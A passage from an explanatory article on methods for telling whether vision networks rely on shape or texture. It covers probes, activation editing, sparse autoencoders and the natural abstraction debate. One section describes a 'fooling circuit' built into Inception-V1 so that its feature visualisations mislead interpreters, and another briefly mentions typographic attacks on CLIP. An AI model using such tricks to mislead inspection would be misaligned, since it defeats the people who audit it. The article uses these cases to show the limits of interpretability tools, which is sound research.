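| Linear probe | Whether the activations also contain shape | Encoding | It can find information that the network never uses, or miss information in a form it can't read |
| Reconstruction | Whether a decoder can recover the outline from the activations | Encoding | The decoder can add an outline or leave out a texture |
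| Feature visualisation | Which pattern activates a unit most | Encoding, weakly | The unit may respond to quite different things in photographs |
| Saliency map | Where in the picture the evidence lies | Reliance, by location only | Fur and outline often lie in the same place |
| Cue conflict | Which label wins when the cues disagree | Preference | The texture can cover more of the picture than the shape and bring contours with it |
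| Cue suppression | How much accuracy the network loses without each cue | Reliance | The treatments differ in strength and damage both cues |
| Direct intervention | Whether the label depends on the encoded shape or texture | Preference in cue-conflict images, reliance in ordinary photographs | The edit can change other information too, or produce activations that no photograph would |

Only direct intervention shows how the information a network encodes affects its output. Other methods show either what the network encodes or what it outputs, and researchers can easily read too much into their results.

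Saliency maps show where in an image a network responds, but not which property it responds to. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, points out that a heatmap over an aircraft's wing doesn't show which property of that region the network has learned. Similarly, if a map highlights the edge of a cat's back, the network could have used the curve of the back or the skin just inside it.

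Measures of encoding and preference can also look alike. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* pairs shape bias with a second ratio, the number of shape units divided by the total number of shape and texture units. With the counts from Islam and colleagues, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scores 349/(349 + 692), or 34%, while its shape bias is about 22%. These figures don't show that the network encodes more shape than it uses, because an untrained ResNet-50 already scores 24% on this ratio.

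A network's measured preference for shape or texture can also depend on the test. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) objects that the usual score discards a large proportion of trials. It proposes a procedure closer to the one with the toy daxes, in which the alternatives are an object of the same shape and one of the same texture. Trained networks gave more shape responses than untrained ones. Training can therefore increase the preference for shape and still produce a network that classifies a cat with elephant texture as an elephant.

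### A cat's outline from a network that answers "elephant"

Suppose a classifier labels the elephant-skinned cat "elephant", but a decoder trained on its activations draws a cat's outline. There are at least four explanations. The network may encode the outline without using it. It may use the outline as evidence for "cat" but give the texture more weight. The decoder may have supplied the outline itself. Or the network may encode the outline as texture. Style transfer draws the edge of the cat in grey folds, so the network could treat that edge as more wrinkled skin, and a decoder could still draw a cat from the positions of the folds.

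The decoder is the easiest to check. If it still produces the cat's outline when given activations from an image of a bottle with elephant-skin texture, the outline came from the decoder.

To separate the other three explanations, the researcher has to edit the activations. The arithmetic is simplest in the last hidden layer, where the score for label $c$ is a weighted sum $w_c\cdot a$ of the activations $a$. The researcher first trains a probe to recognise cat shapes in other cue-conflict images, whatever their texture. This gives a direction $v$ of length 1, and removing the outline means subtracting the part of $a$ that lies along it:

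$$a' = a - (v\cdot a)\,v \qquad\qquad w_c\cdot a' = w_c\cdot a - (v\cdot a)(w_c\cdot v)$$

The score therefore changes only if the label's weights have a component along $v$. Suppose the scores are 9 for "elephant", 6 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", and $v\cdot a = 2$. If the network doesn't use the outline, both $w_{\text{cat}}\cdot v$ and $w_{\text{elephant}}\cdot v$ are 0. If the outline counts towards "cat", $w_{\text{cat}}\cdot v$ might be 1, and if the network treats the outline as wrinkles, $w_{\text{elephant}}\cdot v$ might be 1. A second direction, found in the same way, represents the elephant texture. For simplicity, assume that it is at right angles to $v$ and that removing it lowers only the "elephant" score, by 5 points.

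| Explanation | Cat, elephant and dog scores without the outline | Label without the texture | Label without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded but unused | 6, 9, 5 | cat | cat |
| Used but outweighed | 4, 9, 5 | cat | dog |
| Read as texture | 6, 7, 5 | cat | cat |

Removing only the outline leaves the label at "elephant" in every case, so someone who checked only the label would conclude that the network does not use the outline. The scores distinguish the three explanations. The researcher can also test the outline's effect on the label by removing the texture first, which changes the label to "cat". If removing the outline as well changes it to "dog", the outline was determining which of the two animals the network chose. In the other cases, the "cat" score comes from something else, perhaps the shape of an ear.

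Testing whether the network uses the outline would need several controls. Removing a random direction of the same size shows how much damage any edit does. The network may also store the outline in several directions, so if removing one has no effect, the researcher would need to keep removing directions until a new probe can no longer find the shape. Removal may also leave activations unlike those from any photograph. Replacing the cat's outline component with one from an elephant-skinned bottle keeps the activations more realistic and gives a clearer prediction. If the network uses the outline, the "cat" score should fall and the "bottle" score should rise.

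In earlier layers the weighted sum no longer applies, but the researcher can make the same edits, run the rest of the network and compare the scores and labels. It would also help to decode the edited activations, to check that the edit removed the outline from the picture. The researcher would still need the scores and labels to tell whether the network used what the edit removed.

### Why a picture of a unit's favourite pattern is weak evidence

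Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how far a feature visualisation can differ from what a unit responds to in photographs. They built a "fooling circuit" into Inception-V1, an older convolutional network that already had one unit that responded to feathers and another that responded to doughnuts. They added a small classifier that distinguishes natural photographs from the synthetic images produced during feature visualisation, and connected all three to a new unit. The new unit copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is a synthetic image.

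A visualisation of the new unit shows a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in every ordinary picture. The researchers altered the whole last layer in this way, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The same method could presumably produce a unit that responds to fur but whose visualisation shows the outline of a cat.

They also fooled feature visualisation without a classifier. Visualisation pushes activations far above the values that photographs produce, so they gave a ResNet-50 extra parts that become active only at those higher values. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

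Few people will tamper with a network in this way, so it matters more whether ordinary networks have a similar problem. Geirhos and colleagues made visualisations for the last layer of an unaltered Inception-V1, fed them into the network and compared the activations with those from photographs. On their scale, 1 is the usual similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the visualisations scored about 0, so the network processed a visualisation of "cat" no more like a photograph of a cat than like one of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

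Visualisations also have a mathematical limit, because the input that produces a function's highest value reveals little about its other values. Suppose two units both range from 0 to 1 and share the same highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images. One could still give 0.9 to a photograph of elephant skin and the other 0.1. For someone who knows only the two extreme images and their values, the guess with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which can be wrong by half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this holds for neural networks in general and for several simpler kinds of function. Of the kinds they considered, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input allowed accurate predictions.

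The findings support using feature visualisations to explore hypotheses but not to confirm them. A visualisation that looks like an ear is a good reason to test whether the unit responds to ears, but it isn't evidence that the network recognises cats by their shape. The old shape hypothesis is therefore weaker wherever it rested on such pictures.

The result doesn't transfer directly to reconstructions, which start from the activations of a real photograph and don't maximize a unit's activation. But the same check would be useful for them. If a reconstruction of the elephant-skinned cat matches the original in one layer but produces quite different activations in earlier layers, the network is processing the two pictures differently.

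### Sparse autoencoders and features of shape and texture

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as fur and window blinds. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations from inside a trained network, describes it as a combination of a few features from a large collection, and rebuilds the activations from those features. The reconstruction is another list of numbers rather than an image, so it has no outline to interpret.

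Sharma's version is typical. It takes the 768 activations at one position in the last feature map of an aircraft classifier and computes

$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ contains the activations, $z$ contains 8,192 features and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus 0.01 times the average size of the features, which pushes most features towards zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. The features of an animal classifier might then include one for grey wrinkles and one for pointed ears.

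Researchers have found features for both local shape and object parts. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes features that respond to curves, including curves at orientations for which the network has no single unit. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports separate features for a rabbit's ears, body, face and paws in DINOv2.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2 and trained a linear read-out for each of several tasks. To measure each feature's importance to a task, they multiplied its average activation by its weight in the read-out. The 50 most important features for marking out objects in a picture all followed object contours or other boundaries, while classification used a wider range of features. A network can therefore encode boundaries that matter a great deal for marking out objects but little for classifying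 them. However, a feature can follow a boundary using only local information, so these results don't show that any feature represents an outline as a whole.

Features are also easy to misname. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active, but in a transformer, self-attention mixes information from the rest of the image into each patch. Fel and colleagues found what they call "Elsewhere" features among the most important features for several ImageNet classes. In a photograph of a rabbit, such a feature is active almost everywhere except on the rabbit, but it becomes inactive if the rabbit is removed. A heatmap would suggest that the network relies on the grass, even though the feature depends on the rabbit.

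In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced features in CLIP back to the parts of the image that produced them. One feature was most active on a patch of floor, but a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture was causing the activity. To test their method, they added patches to a blank image. The patches their method identified as most important restored a feature's activity much better than the patches where the feature was most active. Such mismatches affected about 14% of the inspected features in the layer where they were most common. A feature named "fur" because it is active on fur might therefore depend on the animal's head.

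Even a correctly named feature may have little effect on the label. Sharma chose eight features with recognisable meanings, such as landing gear and fuselage windows, and tested each on the 50 patches where it was most active. In one test, Sharma blurred the patch and its neighbours in the photograph, and in another, set the feature to zero at every position.

| Change | Average drop in the correct label's score | Labels changed |
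|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same picture | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero | 0.000 | 0% |

The regions mattered to the classifier, but no single feature decided a label. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over many features. Blurring is also much cruder than removing one feature, since it removes all the shape, texture and markings in a region that can cover 9 of the 49 positions in the feature map. So if blurring a cat's ear changes the label, that isn't evidence that the "ear" feature was responsible. Eight hand-picked features in one network are a small sample, and removing groups of related features might well have had a larger effect.

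Other edits do change a network's output. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed selected features in CLIP and improved its results on three tests of whether it can ignore misleading information. One test used typographic attacks, in which written words in the picture lead the model to the wrong answer. The edits worked best in the middle layers. This shows that features can affect CLIP's decisions, but the misleading cues in these tests were not shape and texture.

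Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, come closest to combining edits with pictures. They start from the observation that features for texture and colour are often active in the same places, so activation maps can't distinguish them. They edit a feature in DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 and use a representation autoencoder to turn the result into an image. For feature $k$ at patch $p$, the edit is

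$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k$$

where $h_p$ contains the patch's activations, $z_{p,k}$ is the strength of the feature and $w_k$ is its direction. With $\gamma = 0$ the edit removes the feature, and with $\gamma = 2$ it doubles it. Adding only the change to the original activations keeps the sparse autoencoder's own errors out of the picture.

In one example, the pictures that activated a feature most showed birds with pale tails, often in flight. The feature could have represented the tail's colour, the tail's position or flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that it represented colour.

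Gu and colleagues tested whether such pictures help by asking an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, to predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. For DINOv3 features on a set of bird photographs, the model was right 66.3% of the time after seeing examples with high activation, 73.0% after also seeing examples with low activation, and 74.8% after seeing the edited reconstructions as well. Adding the reconstructions improved accuracy over the two kinds of example alone in seven of eight comparisons, though the gains were small.

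The edits were not fully reliable either. They moved the feature in the intended direction 64.4% of the time for single-patch features and 87.0% for whole-image features. An edited picture is therefore a useful hypothesis about what a feature represents, but the decoder can make errors. The evaluation covered only the features and did not test whether a classifier would change its label.

Islam and colleagues studied shape and texture more directly, although they used ordinary units rather than sparse features. They kept only the units most specific to one cue and trained new read-outs on them to mark the objects in a picture. Texture units gave better results than shape units in the ImageNet-trained network, while shape units did better in the network trained on stylised images. These results fit the two networks' preferences, but because the read-outs were new, the experiment shows which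 units contain useful information, not which ones the original classifier used.

None of these studies edits a classifier's shape and texture features on cue-conflict images and then checks whether the label changes. Everything needed for this experiment is available. A researcher could train a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-50 and find the features that follow the shape category across textures and those that follow the texture category across shapes. Removing each group separately, with random groups of equal strength as a control, would show whether the label "elephant" depends on the shape features or the texture features.

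### Texture bias and human-like concepts

Texture bias is also used as evidence in a broader argument about whether AI systems form the same concepts as people. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. He uses "abstraction" to mean a short summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. For example, an astronomer predicting a planet's orbit can treat the star as a heavy point and ignore everything else about it. Wentworth claims that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds and machines converge on approximately the same ones.

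In *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Callum McDougall (2021) considered texture bias as a possible counterexample to the hypothesis. People naturally identify a cat by its shape, but networks given the same photographs appeared to have learned to use texture instead. McDougall gave several reasons for thinking this didn't refute the hypothesis.

McDougall suggested that the networks may have relied on texture because they were too weak. He cited the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's idea that very simple models are easy to understand, stronger ones use confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones, and models near human level become understandable again. Texture bias could belong to this "valley of confused abstractions". Another possible reason was that people learn from moving scenes, while the networks learned from still pictures. To survive a leaping tiger,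 a person had to notice its large orange shape rather than analyse its fur. McDougall therefore expected networks trained on video to recognise shapes better. He also thought that the networks' architecture favoured texture.

One commenter agreed that convolution should favour repeating patterns, and another asked whether video generators such as Sora should then have less texture bias. In a separate discussion, a commenter attributed texture bias to random crops and pointed out that a network modelled on primate vision had the same bias. Someone replied that it isn't sensible to say whether data or built-in tendencies matter more, because what a network learns depends on both.

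Later results support some of these explanations better than others. Moving pictures aren't necessary for a preference for shape, since Lu and colleagues produced a strong shape preference with still photographs that imitated a child's developing vision. Convolution isn't the main cause of the preference for texture, because replacing it with self-attention hardly changed ResNet-50's shape bias. Hermann and colleagues found that cropping the training images contributes to the texture preference, but ResNet-50 still preferred texture without it. The explanation based on data and built-in tendencies is well supported, because training made the largest difference and architectures still differed under the same training.

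The evidence that the early networks were too weak is mixed. ViT-22B came fairly close to human shape bias, and the best recent transformers solved far more visual anagrams than ResNet-50 did. But Lu and colleagues got a high shape bias from an ordinary ResNet-50, so a network doesn't have to be large or new to prefer shape. Most networks in the recent New York University study still failed on outlines filled with crosses.

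Texture bias has a more basic problem as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is mainly about the concepts a system forms rather than the ones it uses to choose a label. A network could have a good concept of a cat's shape and still label a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant". The concept it used would not be alien either, because people recognise elephant skin too. Texture even fits Wentworth's definition of a natural abstraction quite well, since a few statistics summarise a large area of skin.

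The concepts a network forms also depend on the information in its input. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post critical of the natural abstractions hypothesis, describes two identical systems, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera. If only the first forms a concept of blue, that is hardly evidence against natural abstractions, because the second never received colour information. Similarly, a network trained on small crops of fur receives only limited information about the shape of a cat.

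Tests of whole shapes are more relevant than measures of shape bias. ResNet-50's activations grouped the visual anagrams by their tiles and not by the animals they show, which is a real difference from people. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP did much better, but they learned from captions that people wrote, so they could have picked up human categories from the words. DINOv2 trained without captions or labels and still solved most of the pairs, so it is the best evidence among these networks that a system can learn something like human shape categories from pictures alone.

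DINOv2's features are mixed evidence that networks share human abstractions. Separate features for a rabbit's ears and paws resemble parts that people would name, but an "Elsewhere" feature, which is among the most important for classification, doesn't correspond to any everyday concept. Another commenter cited agreement with the brain as a sign of shared abstractions, but this is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2021, because Loke and colleagues could predict brain recordings equally well from texture features.
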